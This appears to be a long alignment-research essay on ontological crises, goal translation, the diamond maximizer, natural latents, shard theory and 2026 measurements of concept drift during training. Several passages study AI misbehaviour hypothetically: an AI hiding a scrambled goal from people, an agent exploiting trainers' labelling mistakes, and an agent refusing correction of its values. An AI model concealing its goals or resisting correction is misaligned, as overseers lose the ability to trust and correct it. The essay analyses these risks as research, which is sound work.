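De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original, which is true for the ends of the corridor. But if the agent starts on the middle square of five, the translation returns it to that square with a probability of only 28%, and otherwise almost always puts it on an adjacent square.

The probabilities for each new state must add up to one, so the map has to translate every new state into old ones, even a state that resembles none of them. If the old model contained only "clip" and "no clip", the map would have to translate a clip-shaped speck into one of these or a mixture of both. The choice would depend on how specks behave and what readings they produce, not on whether office workers would call them clips.

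De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. It doesn't yet handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths or continuous models. De Blanc also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. One suggestion from later forum discussions is that people mostly keep their everyday model, without reinterpreting their values, and consult physics only when they need a better prediction. An example from those discussions is a person whose values rest on ancestor worship and who stops believing in it. That person could reasonably translate their values by going on valuing the same things for other reasons, adopting a more abstract idea of making ancestors happy, or dropping only the values that the old belief had distorted, and each translation would lead to a different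 life.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation. Its ontologies describe any possible course of events $\xi$ by a list of numbers, one for each feature. If $\hat\lambda$ is one ontology and $\lambda$ another, a linear ontology translation is a linear function $\Psi$ with

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi))=\lambda(\xi)$$

for every $\xi$. In other words, each feature of the second ontology is a weighted sum of features of the first. Such a translation reproduces the second ontology's features exactly, but it may not exist. Suppose a new model records whether there is a springy loop and whether there is paper, each as 0 or 1, while the old model recorded whether there were both. No weighted sum of the new features is 0 when only one of them is present and 1 when both are.

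### An agent that never gives up its ontology

In a forum discussion of ontological crises, a commenter objected that many agents would never have one. Suppose an agent's prior, the probabilities it starts with, covers only hypotheses in one ontology, and its utility function uses the same ontology. Evidence can shift the agent between those hypotheses, but can't lead it to one outside the ontology. As strange observations pile up, the agent will either become more confused or, if the ontology is rich enough, model them within it. The utility function still applies in both cases, although it may no longer correspond to the world in the way its designers intended.

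If this is right, de Blanc's crisis happens only to agents that can replace their ontology. Agents that can't aren't necessarily safe, since a goal can keep its exact wording but lose its connection to the things people had in mind. The designers would also get no warning, because nothing has gone wrong from the agent's point of view.

The post ranked the ways a translated goal could go wrong. It rated a completely scrambled goal as somewhat less dangerous than one that resembles the original but contains many errors, because people might notice the first and miss the second. The commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI about as clever as people would understand that keeping them happy helps it, so it could hide a scrambled goal too.

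### The diamond maximizer

The standard test case for these problems is an agent that has to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. People chose diamond because this definition seems precise. If the goal is still hard to specify, the difficulty can't come only from the complexity of human values.

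The definition also removes the incentive to shrink the product. A paperclip maximizer gains by making its clips smaller, but the diamond maximizer counts atoms, so it gains nothing by dividing a diamond into specks. It would even lose a little, because atoms on a bare surface have fewer than four carbon neighbours and so don't count. In a cube five nanometres across, roughly one atom in ten is on the surface.

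Even this definition includes things that aren't diamond. In butyl rubber, about a quarter of the carbon atoms are bound to four others. That hardly matters to a maximizer, because it can do better with diamond, where nearly every atom fits the definition. A more serious case is lonsdaleite, a rarer form of carbon in which each atom also has four carbon neighbours, but the atoms stack in a different pattern. A maximizer that followed the definition would have no reason to prefer diamond to lonsdaleite. The difference might matter to a jeweller but not to a manufacturer of cutting tools.

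Arbital distinguishes two further problems. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something more basic than quarks. Even if they do, they may not be able to find diamonds in the agent's model of the world. The second problem is severe for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that could predict its sensor readings. A program that predicts them well probably represents diamonds somehow, but no general rule exists for finding that representation in an arbitrary program.

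Arbital illustrates the first problem with hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms. In its model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics.

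A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are really six-proton nuclei with their electrons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and reports that nobody has proposed a formula for it. This agent can't take the step because none of its hypotheses contains protons. Its best remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent might then try to make diamonds out of the classical carbon it supposes exists outside the simulation, though according to Arbital it isn't obvious what the agent would actually do.

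This is the forum objection worked out in detail. The agent never abandons its ontology and its utility function never changes, but it probably won't produce the diamonds its programmers wanted. Arbital adds that the agent behaves the same whether it gives zero probability to universes made of quarks or gives the same utility to everything that happens in them. Either way, it behaves exactly as if it cared only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

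### Edge cases in the new model

Rebinding may also raise questions that the old ontology could not express. An agent that knew only atomic physics would have no opinion about neutrons. Once it learns of them, it finds that some carbon atoms have two more than usual. These carbon-14 atoms are heavier but form the same chemical bonds. Neither physics nor the old goal determines whether they count as carbon for the purpose of making diamonds. Arbital compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the same parts as human brains but in different proportions. A new description of a person in terms of brain regions and abilities would implicitly determine whether a chimpanzee counts as one.

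Such problems are more likely to come from ordinary changes in how an agent represents the world than from new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would often find more efficient ways to represent the same things. According to Arbital, these changes would probably disrupt a goal long before the agent discovered new laws of physics.

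Arbital suggests several partial remedies. The designers could restrict the agent to models written in a causal language that people can search for categories. They could then look for diamond by its structure, as something made of units that each contain six each of three smaller things and bind to four similar units in a tetrahedral pattern. They could instead have the agent treat diamonds as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. When the agent was unsure, it could ask its programmers. But it would also have to find the programmers in its new model, and if its goal described them as made of carbon atoms, it might find only quantum fields.

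A commenter on Arbital's entry thinks the toy example creates much of the difficulty. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which nobody would do for human values. If the agent learned from experience what a programmer is, it could use the same learning mechanism after its model of physics changed. A later forum comment makes a similar point about large language models. Such a model encodes facts about diamond's hardness, crystal structure, price and uses, and these facts fit together in so many ways that only one translation into another ontology could preserve them all.

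These replies seem right about ordinary diamonds, since no competent learner with that much information would lose track of the stone in a ring. But a language model has mostly learned facts about things that exist, and the tennis example showed that many rules can agree on every observed case and differ elsewhere. An agent that relearned "diamond" after each change of theory could identify the stone in the ring correctly every time and still give a different answer each time about whether lonsdaleite is diamond.

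### Concepts that must survive translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different hidden variables to explain them. Each agent's variable must explain everything that connects the two parts, so someone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The paper calls this condition mediation.

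Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out its value. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof is short. Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share. If each part alone determines Alice's variable, then Bob's variable must determine it too. In the other direction, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since knowing $X_1$ explains its connection with $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. For Alice's guarantee to hold in both cases, each part alone must determine her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

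The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is close to a natural latent. Anyone can estimate it very precisely from one small region of the gas, and once they know it, the detailed state of that region gives almost no further information about a region some distance away. This helps de Blanc's agent with the temperature goal, because any new model that predicts both regions equally well and explains their connection must determine the temperature, even if it contains no atoms.

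The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair. After the person sees one batch, their uncertainty about the other's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the result.

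But the guarantee requires the two models to agree in their predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and in the corridor example they don't. The old model predicts that walking from the left end to the right takes three moves, and the new one predicts four. The theorem is more useful when the old theory was right about some things and only its explanation has changed. Diamond may be such a case. A chemist can identify the material from either half of a stone, and given the material and the orientation of the crystal, the small irregularities in one half reveal little about those in the other. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss diamonds, and they point out that the theorem shows only that a translation exists, which the agents still have to find.

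In *The Plan* (2025), an end-of-year update, Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and lists what is still missing, including how a mind would represent such concepts and how to find the laws that connect them. A commenter on the update doubts that the approach will reach the concepts people care about most, because concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, and a mind that works differently may have no use for them.

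### What a paperclip needs from the new model

The concept of a paperclip depends less than the concept of a diamond on what matter is made of. If physicists replaced quarks with something else in their theories, clips would still hold paper, and nobody would wonder whether they were still clips. A rule that identifies paperclips by whether they hold paper together concerns what happens to the sheets when someone picks up a report, and every acceptable theory has to predict that correctly. The rule also allows materials other than steel, since a plastic device can do the same job.

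But this advantage may disappear if the new ontology describes actions and uses differently. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match human ones best in the purely predictive study of nature, and wouldn't be surprised if the AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts of what an agent can do with things, and a still worse one for concepts that depend on the agent's own workings, such as "easy to understand". If he is right, an alien mind might share our concept of carbon but not our concept of a fastener. The paperclip goal would then be more vulnerable than the diamond goal to a new way of thinking about uses, though still less vulnerable to a new theory of matter.

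Wentworth is more optimistic about shared concepts, but gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right. If human concepts didn't translate at all, Wentworth argues, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human. It would replace people with things that used fewer resources and we wouldn't consider human, much as a paperclip maximizer would replace clips with specks.

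Under most of the philosophers' theories, whether an object is a paperclip also depends on things outside the object. The agent would have to find these in its new model as well. The table gives some ways this could go wrong.

| What makes it a paperclip | What the agent has to find | How the search could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to hold paper | Paper, and cases of holding | Tiny flakes of film may fit the new description of paper |
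| A history of copying | Earlier clips, and the reasons people copied them | Almost any causal link to an old clip may pass as copying |
| The maker's intention | Makers and their intentions | A model of neurons may contain nothing labelled "intention" |
| Acceptance by a community | People, and their acceptance | Simulated people may count, and the machine can create them |

The last row shows how a new ontology could weaken the safeguard of requiring people's acceptance. Suppose the agent comes to think of people as patterns of information, as some philosophers do. A program that ran the right pattern would then count as a person to the agent, and the agent could run a million programs that liked specks. To prevent this, the designers would have to foresee the change and specify which people they meant in terms that would still apply after it.

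Natural latents may help with some of these rows. Any two clips from the same factory reveal the same design, so the design is a fair candidate for a concept other minds would share. You can't tell from a single clip that people use it for paper, but you could learn this by watching either of two separate offices for a day. The custom of clipping paper together may therefore be a natural latent across offices, even though it isn't one across clips. A machine that shared the concept would still have to decide whether it covered an object no office had ever used.

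Asking people about each new object would avoid some of this, if they were available to answer. But participants in one forum exchange pointed out that an AI searching among imagined outcomes would often have to answer for them. Whether a human would accept an outcome would then depend on what "human" and "accept" meant in the AI's model.

### Valuing diamonds without a definition

The diamond maximizer needs a definition that gives the right answer wherever it searches. In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that an agent could come to value diamonds without one. In Turner's story, a large model first learns about the world from recorded data and is trained to imitate people. It already has a concept of diamond when trainers start rewarding it for approaching diamonds and penalizing it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object. Later tasks, such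 as mazes and games of chess, also end with a diamond.

Turner expects this training to strengthen an influence on the agent's decisions that amounts to "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". Turner calls such influences shards, and each is active only in some situations. The diamond shard would use the agent's existing concept of diamond. Researchers can partly check whether further training preserves a stored concept by measuring changes in concept directions. If training does preserve the concept, the agent will steer towards typical diamonds without anyone having to specify how pure a diamond must be.

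Turner argues that an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for things that fool its concept of a diamond. The worry is that a clever agent would search for whatever activates that concept most strongly, as the image optimizers did with their scores. Turner compares the agent to a person who wants to spend time with friends. That person could look for whatever experience their future self would rate most highly as time with friends, but they can predict that they would end up daydreaming alone, so their wish for company gives them no reason to do it.

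This argument is convincing for objects that the agent would recognize as fakes, but it doesn't cover objects that the agent's concept includes. If a machine's concept of a paperclip includes specks, the machine isn't fooling itself when it makes them, and it can predict the result accurately without finding anything wrong with it. Turner's agent is safer than a maximizer mainly because it steers towards typical cases and has less reason to pursue strange ones.

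Turner stresses that the agent in the story would make a great many diamonds but would have other goals too, so it would not be a diamond maximizer. Turner thinks it is extremely hard, and unnatural, to create an agent that settles on maximizing one familiar quantity. Turner also lists a change of ontology as an open problem. For example, an agent that thinks it is a robot might learn that it is really a program running across many servers. If it valued being near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" now meant.

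### Soares on what reflection would leave

Nate Soares praised the proposal for being concrete but doubted that it would work. He argued that an agent trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think well. If the trainers added tasks that required thought, the rewards would also strengthen drives to understand the world or use memory efficiently. Even the agent's diamond-related motivation would probably be a mixture, including drives towards glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, and being near diamonds whether or not more of them existed.

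Soares's main objection is that the diamond drive, even if it were the strongest during training, might not survive once the agent examines its own drives and resolves the conflicts between them. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who noticed this conflict might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby. The stronger feeling doesn't necessarily prevail. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Soares thinks the outcome that best satisfies such a mixture of drives would probably be a universe full of something other than diamond.

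Turner replied that an agent which chooses mainly by how many diamonds will result would reject any change that made it stop valuing diamonds, because it could predict the change would lead to fewer of them. The other drives could remain. An agent that valued both diamonds and staples could divide its resources between them, and might use each comet for whichever product it suited better. Turner agreed that the outcome of reflection could depend on details and that the argument needs a proper theory of how several values combine.

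Turner's reply is strong against one part of the objection. If the diamond drive is in control, and the agent understands a proposed change well enough to predict its effects, the agent has a clear reason to refuse it. But Turner assumes that the diamond drive would be in control, which Soares doubts. For the reply to work, the agent must also recognize a change when it happens. An agent that redescribes diamonds in the terms of a new theory may believe that it is keeping the same value. It would check the new description against the diamonds it knows and find no loss, because all the candidate descriptions classify those diamonds correctly.

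The two were also discussing different tasks. Soares says the diamond problem was originally a challenge to build an agent that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to direct a mind toward a chosen goal. An agent that makes plenty of diamonds alongside other things doesn't meet that challenge. It might still be a better model for anyone who wants a useful machine, since few people who order paperclips want as many as possible.

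### When the trainers reward a fake

Wentworth raised a different objection to Turner's story. People make predictable mistakes when they label examples, and the agent may learn those mistakes. If the trainers sometimes reward it for approaching a convincing imitation, a drive towards whatever people take for a diamond fits the rewards better than a drive towards real diamonds. Wentworth suggested that the better-fitting drive would gain strength exponentially, while Turner thought the effect might be roughly proportional to the number of errors.

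The outcome depends heavily on how rewards strengthen drives. Suppose the trainers reward 1,000 approaches, ten of them to imitations. The drive towards real diamonds accounts for 990 of the rewards, and the drive towards apparent diamonds accounts for all 1,000. If each reward adds the same amount to every drive that accounts for it, the two drives end up almost equally strong. If each imitation instead doubles the relative strength of the drive towards apparent diamonds, that drive ends up 1,024 times as strong as the other. Wentworth later said that the objection didn't depend on exponential growth. Long training on varied examples could have the same effect, as could any competition between drives in which a small advantage decides the winner.

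Turner answered that the agent would already know about diamonds when training started but would never have seen the trainers hand out rewards, so it would be more likely to connect the rewards with diamonds. Many of the rewards would also come from games and other tasks where no imitation could mislead anyone. Wentworth replied that "real diamonds and good imitations" is an ordinary concept too, since people use both in the same kinds of jewellery. Trainers can add correctly labelled imitations, but only ones they can recognise as imitations.

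The order of events may matter as much as the number of errors. Another participant suggested that an agent might come to endorse its drive towards real diamonds before it understood how the trainers made mistakes. It could then avoid exploiting those mistakes, because it would know that the resulting rewards would change its values. Wentworth called this argument valid but expected the agent to learn the errors first, since that is easier than managing one's own training. In that case, Turner's argument about stability would work against the trainers. An agent that valued apparent diamonds would predict that switching to real ones would leave it with fewer apparent diamonds, so it would refuse the correction.

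## What training does to the stored concept

Turner's case for an agent that values diamonds assumes that the agent keeps using its existing concept of diamond. But training can alter a stored concept even without an ontological crisis. In 2026, several groups measured how concepts move inside neural networks during training, and their results look contradictory. After reinforcement learning on maths problems, the average directions of 18 maths concepts in one language model had turned by at most about 0.2 degrees. In another model, a direction that separates maths problems from trivia questions had turned by about 63 degrees.

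### How to find a concept in a network

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. We can treat a list of 1,000 numbers as an arrow in a space with 1,000 dimensions. To look for a network's concept of a paperclip, researchers could show the network photographs with and without paperclips and record its activations at one layer.

They could then average the arrows for the paperclip photographs. That average may reveal little about paperclips in particular, since the arrows for all photographs may point in much the same direction. Subtracting one average from another removes whatever the two groups share:

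$$d=\text{average activation with a paperclip}-\text{average activation without one}$$

This difference is a concept direction because it separates examples of the concept from other inputs. Another way to get a concept direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation. The probe's list of weights is the direction.

Researchers measure how far training has moved a direction by computing it again in the trained network and taking the cosine of the angle between the old and new versions. The cosine is 1 if the direction hasn't moved and 0 if it has turned 90 degrees. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine.

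### Capsule Lens

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, describe the region that a concept's members occupy as a capsule. This is a cone around a central axis, with a minimum and a maximum length for the arrows inside it. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the activations of $m$ examples, the axis is their average direction:

$$a=\frac{\bar r}{\|\bar r\|},\qquad \bar r=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{x_i}{\|x_i\|}$$

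The span is the cosine distance from the axis to the farthest example:

$$s=\max_i\left(1-\frac{\langle x_i,a\rangle}{\|x_i\|}\right)$$

The shortest and longest examples set the limits on length. If $a^{(0)}$ is the axis in the original network and $a^{(t)}$ the axis after $t$ steps of training, the drift is

$$\Delta a=1-\langle a^{(0)},a^{(t)}\rangle$$

Tang and colleagues fitted nearly 260,000 capsules to various concepts, layers and networks, using 50 examples for each capsule. On average, a capsule contained 94% of the members left out of the fitting.

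However, the capsules for visual concepts held nearly as many non-members as members. When the researchers tested equal numbers of each, only 50% to 55% of the images inside a capsule were members. In the language layers of Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both images and text, the average figures imply that a capsule held about 95% of members and about 92% of non-members. Capsules for groups of related words did better. In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 79% of the items inside them were members.

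An optimizer that used a visual capsule as its concept of a paperclip could therefore satisfy it with almost any picture. Shrinking the capsules helps only a little. When the researchers tightened each limit to exclude the most extreme fifth of the examples, the capsules lost about a third of the unseen members, but the share of a visual capsule's contents that were members rose by only about six percentage points. Tang and colleagues chose the capsule for its simplicity and don't claim that concepts really have this shape. A capsule gives the rough position of a concept's members, so tracking it through training shows how that position moves but not which objects the network would start accepting or rejecting.

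### Three training runs

Tang and colleagues tracked capsules through three training runs. In one run, they trained CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, from scratch. In the other two, they used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen2-VL at answering questions about images and Qwen2.5-1.5B at solving maths problems. The table gives drift as a cosine distance.

| Training | Drift of the axis | Change in span |
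|---|---|---|
| CLIP from scratch | 0.65 to 0.87 in the last layer measured (70 to 82 degrees) | From 0.60 to 0.28 on average in that layer |
| Reinforcement learning on image questions | About 0.026 in the last layer (13 degrees), close to zero in earlier ones | Almost none |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | Below 0.000007 on average at every layer (0.2 degrees) | Almost none for most concepts |

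CLIP was still forming its concepts, so large movements are unsurprising. Tang and colleagues started measuring at the tenth pass through the data, because a network with random weights has no meaningful axes. All the concepts moved by similar amounts. Across the five layers measured, the total drift of the 20 most stable concepts was only about a fifth less than that of the 20 that moved most.

In the maths run, the last-layer spans of seven of the 18 concepts changed by more than 0.005. The clearest case was the minute as a unit of time, whose span fell from 0.711 to 0.594. Tang and colleagues describe this as a sharpening of the concept, but the span depends only on which of 50 examples is farthest from the axis. If the other 49 already lay within the smaller span, one unusual example moving about seven degrees closer to the axis could have caused the same fall.

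### A separating direction that turned

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a public version that someone else had trained with reinforcement learning on school maths. Nabi used 200 maths problems to represent reasoning and 200 trivia questions to represent factual recall, with the two groups roughly matched for length. Nabi recorded the activation at the end of each prompt in all 28 layers and measured the difference between the two groups.

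In the original model, the difference between the two averages separated the groups with 99.75% accuracy at the best layer. A probe that used all 1,024 numbers in the activation did no better. After reinforcement learning, a new probe still reached 99.5%, but the separating direction had changed. The cosine between the new and original directions averaged 0.453 across the layers and was as low as 0.17 in the middle of the network. Directions from separately trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445.

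Nabi also compared each prompt's activation before and after training, without using the labels. The cosine distance averaged 0.24 and grew with depth, from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.51 in the last. Training had therefore moved the activations as a whole, as well as the difference between the groups.

Nabi did not train the later version, so any other difference between the two sets of weights would also appear as an effect of reinforcement learning. Nabi also did not measure how far unrelated directions had turned, and they may have turned just as far. It is doubtful that the direction represents reasoning, because a classifier that used only which words each prompt contained separated the groups with 96% accuracy. Much of the difference may therefore be vocabulary.

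### Features and the distance between classes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues kept a set of directions fixed and measured how much a model used each one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features. Theirs used 32 features per activation, drawn from a dictionary of 12,288. They trained the dictionary on activations from 13 stages of a reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then froze it.

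Du and colleagues measured overlap as the number of features active at both the start and a later stage, divided by the number active at either. This overlap fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. If a single prompt had 32 active features at each stage, an overlap of 0.716 would mean that about 27 stayed the same and five were replaced.

The largest changes occurred near the model's output. Features for paragraph breaks, arithmetic operators and mathematical notation grew stronger, while features for the people, things and units in a problem grew weaker. Adding the strengthened directions to the original model's activations raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Most of this gain came from the format, so reinforcement learning had mainly changed how strongly the model used directions it already had.

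This method can't show directly that a concept has rotated, because it keeps the directions fixed. A rotation would appear as a different mix of features, or fall within the roughly half of the variation that the dictionary leaves unexplained. The overlap of 0.716 is therefore compatible with the concepts having rotated or not.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained four language models on maths and programming, and tracked seven concepts, such as refusing harmful requests, flattering the user and seeking power. Like Nabi, they took the difference between two averages, but they measured its length:

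$$\text{separation ratio}=\frac{\|d_{\text{after}}\|}{\|d_{\text{before}}\|}$$

A ratio below 1 means the two classes have moved closer together. Supervised training lowered the ratio for several concepts, while reinforcement learning mostly left it near 1. The size of these changes correlated with changes in the models' behaviour, at strengths between 0.57 and 0.95.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times those of the reinforcement learning runs, which also included a penalty for departing from the original model. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised training and strengthened it, the ratio for refusal in one model recovered from 0.87 to 0.92.

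The ratio also doesn't measure angles, so it would be exactly 1 if a concept direction turned 63 degrees and kept its length. Elcock and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps classes apart is therefore consistent with Nabi's finding, since Nabi's two groups were still easy to separate after their direction had moved.

### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues averaged a concept's members, while Nabi took a difference between classes. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the members' average activation is $c+d/2$ and the non-members' is $c-d/2$, where $c$ is the part they share and $d$ is perpendicular to it. Training leaves $c$ alone and turns $d$ to a new direction, still perpendicular to $c$, with a cosine of 0.45 to the old one. If $q$ is the length of $d/2$ divided by the length of $c$, the members' average direction drifts by

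$$0.55\,\frac{q^2}{1+q^2}$$

The drift is 0.275 when $d/2$ is as long as $c$, 0.0054 when it is a tenth as long, and 0.000055 when it is a hundredth as long. The same rotation can look large or negligible, depending on how much the activations have in common. Activations for different visual concepts probably have a lot in common, which would explain why their capsules include so many non-members.

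But the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To bring the drift down to 0.000007, the shared part would have to be about 280 times as long as $d/2$. Nabi also found an average movement of 0.24 when comparing individual prompts, which involves no difference between classes. If the activations in Tang and colleagues' maths run had each moved that far in independent directions, most of the movement would have cancelled out in the average, but the axis of 50 examples would still have drifted by about 0.005, hundreds of times more than it did.

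The position in the text where each study read the activation may explain more of the gap. Nabi read it at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer, and reinforcement learning often changes how answers begin. Tang and colleagues read it at the word that expressed the concept. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap, because Nabi's direction turned most in the middle of the network, while Tang and colleagues found almost no drift in the average axis at early, middle or late layers. The subject matter doesn't explain it either, because some of Nabi's maths problems came from the same collection as the 18 maths concepts.

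The main cause is probably the models themselves. The maths training run used only 500 problems, raised accuracy from 51.2% to 53.6% and barely changed the network, while the public version that Nabi tested clearly differs a lot from the original. Applying both measures to each pair of models would test this, but none of these studies did so.

### A moved code and a changed boundary

For a goal concept, what matters is which objects it accepts, and a concept can change its position in the network without changing that. Suppose the original network counts an object with activation $h$ as a paperclip when $w\cdot h+k>0$. Training then turns every activation into $h'=Ah+b$, where $A$ is a matrix with an inverse. If the rule changes to match, with

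$$w'=(A^{-1})^{\top}w,\qquad k'=k-w'\cdot b,$$

then $w'\cdot h'+k'=w\cdot h+k$ for every object. The new direction $w'$ may be far from $w$, yet no object has crossed the boundary.

Training can also change what counts as a paperclip without changing any of the measurements described here. Suppose ordinary clips score about 3 on the rule, pens about −3, and a clip-shaped speck −0.1. If training raises only the speck's score, to 0.1, the rule would count the speck as a paperclip. The average of the ordinary clips, the direction that separates them from pens, and the accuracy on both would stay the same.

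Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, shows that a code can change a lot without losing its information. Probes that could read a small model's activations fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further steps of training. Dingeto then used pairs of old and new activations for the same inputs, without labels, to fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift, like the one above). The map restored the probes' normal accuracy in all nine cases. A rotation alone repaired only about half the drift, so the code had also stretched or sheared. Dingeto cites a concurrent study by Duan that reports the same decay and repair in models with two billion and seven billion parameters.

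In a different experiment by Dingeto, training removed information from a model's activations by pushing them towards reconstructions of themselves that kept only part of it. The model predicted text as well as before, but the information was gone, so even freshly trained probes lost accuracy. An old probe's failure therefore isn't enough to show that a concept has changed.

Image networks behave in a similar way. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained one on a series of classification tasks while replaying examples from earlier tasks. The network stayed accurate on the first task, although its activations for the same test images drifted further with each new task. These activations still clustered by class. When Si and Qin penalized movement of the old activations, accuracy on the first task stayed about the same, but the network learned later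 tasks less well.

These tests all used familiar inputs, so they can't show that the boundary stayed the same for unfamiliar ones. A map fitted to activations for office clips may be accurate for clips and wrong for specks. If the fitting examples never vary in some direction, they don't determine what the map's output should be when inputs vary in that direction, just as a few labelled days don't determine which other days are good for tennis.

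If a concept's code moves, an agent's goal can also change directly when the part that reads the code stays fixed. Suppose engineers define a paperclip by a frozen probe's score and let the network underneath keep learning. The network might still distinguish clips from pens, but the probe's score would gradually stop separating them, and the optimizer would pursue whatever the probe now scored highly. The danger is smaller when the reader is trained along with the code, as it was in Si and Qin's networks.

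### Concepts that no agent was pursuing

No agent in these experiments had the concept under study as its goal. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded correct answers or working programs, and a concept such as a minute was at most a means to a right answer. The closest case is DiRL, a training method that Nabi discusses but did not run. It guides exploration during reinforcement learning with a fixed direction, taken from the original model, that separates reasoning from memorization. Nabi points out that an old direction can be useful for exploration even after the model's own direction has turned.

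Strong training pressure can change a model's behaviour while leaving its stored features much the same, as happened in one of Du and colleagues' runs. The model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens (text fragments) to nine, because a bare answer still earned the reward. On other problems it still wrote responses of normal length, and its features for arithmetic remained stable.

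Training might favour stretching a goal concept instead of causing it by accident. If an agent were rewarded for every object that fit its own concept of a paperclip, a looser concept would lead to more reward. Turner would expect an agent that cared about paperclips to resist such a change, at least if it could foresee the change. Researchers could test this by letting an agent use its stored concept to choose which objects to make, continuing to train it, and checking at every stage whether it accepts specks and new devices that hold paper as well as ordinary clips.

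## Keeping the optimizer close to familiar cases

Designers can't test a machine's concept of a paperclip on every object it might think of making. They could instead try to keep the machine close to the clips that people already know. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* starts with the concept itself. In its example, someone has a set of numbers in mind and tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in the set, but 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers:

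| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| Odd | Infinitely many |
| Odd, from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime, from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule will choose "odd", which also accepts −1 and $9^{999}$. The last rule accepts only the known members, so a machine with a similar rule for paperclips could never make one. A conservative concept lies between these extremes, as a simple rule that fits the known members and accepts as little else as possible. Arbital doesn't specify how much extra complexity a narrower rule is worth. "Prime, from 3 to 19" is narrower than "odd, from 3 to 19", but it would be wrong if the person would have accepted 9.

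Penalizing an ordinary classifier 100 times as heavily for false positives as for false negatives, which commenters on the entry suggested, wouldn't produce the same result in this example. "Odd" classifies all seven numbers correctly, so its penalty is zero, and a learner that prefers simple rules would still choose it. A conservative learner has to avoid unfamiliar cases even when no example shows that they are wrong.

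Familiar cases aren't always good ones. One example on Arbital is an AI that people train to produce smiles by showing it smiling faces. If it learned a simple concept of a smile, it could fill the world with molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept might require real people who feel pleasure, but an AI that also used only familiar methods might still give those people heroin.

### The burrito problem

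In Arbital's burrito problem, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If none of the examples contained botulinum toxin, nothing in them would make the simplest rule exclude it. The trainers could add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the AI might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would exclude all three because the five burritos contained none of them, so nobody would have to list every poison.

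The concept has to apply to burritos, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Arbital also proposes conservative planning, which favours familiar ways of reaching a goal. For example, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito with nanomachines. If an unfamiliar step had large advantages, the AI could ask the user before taking it.

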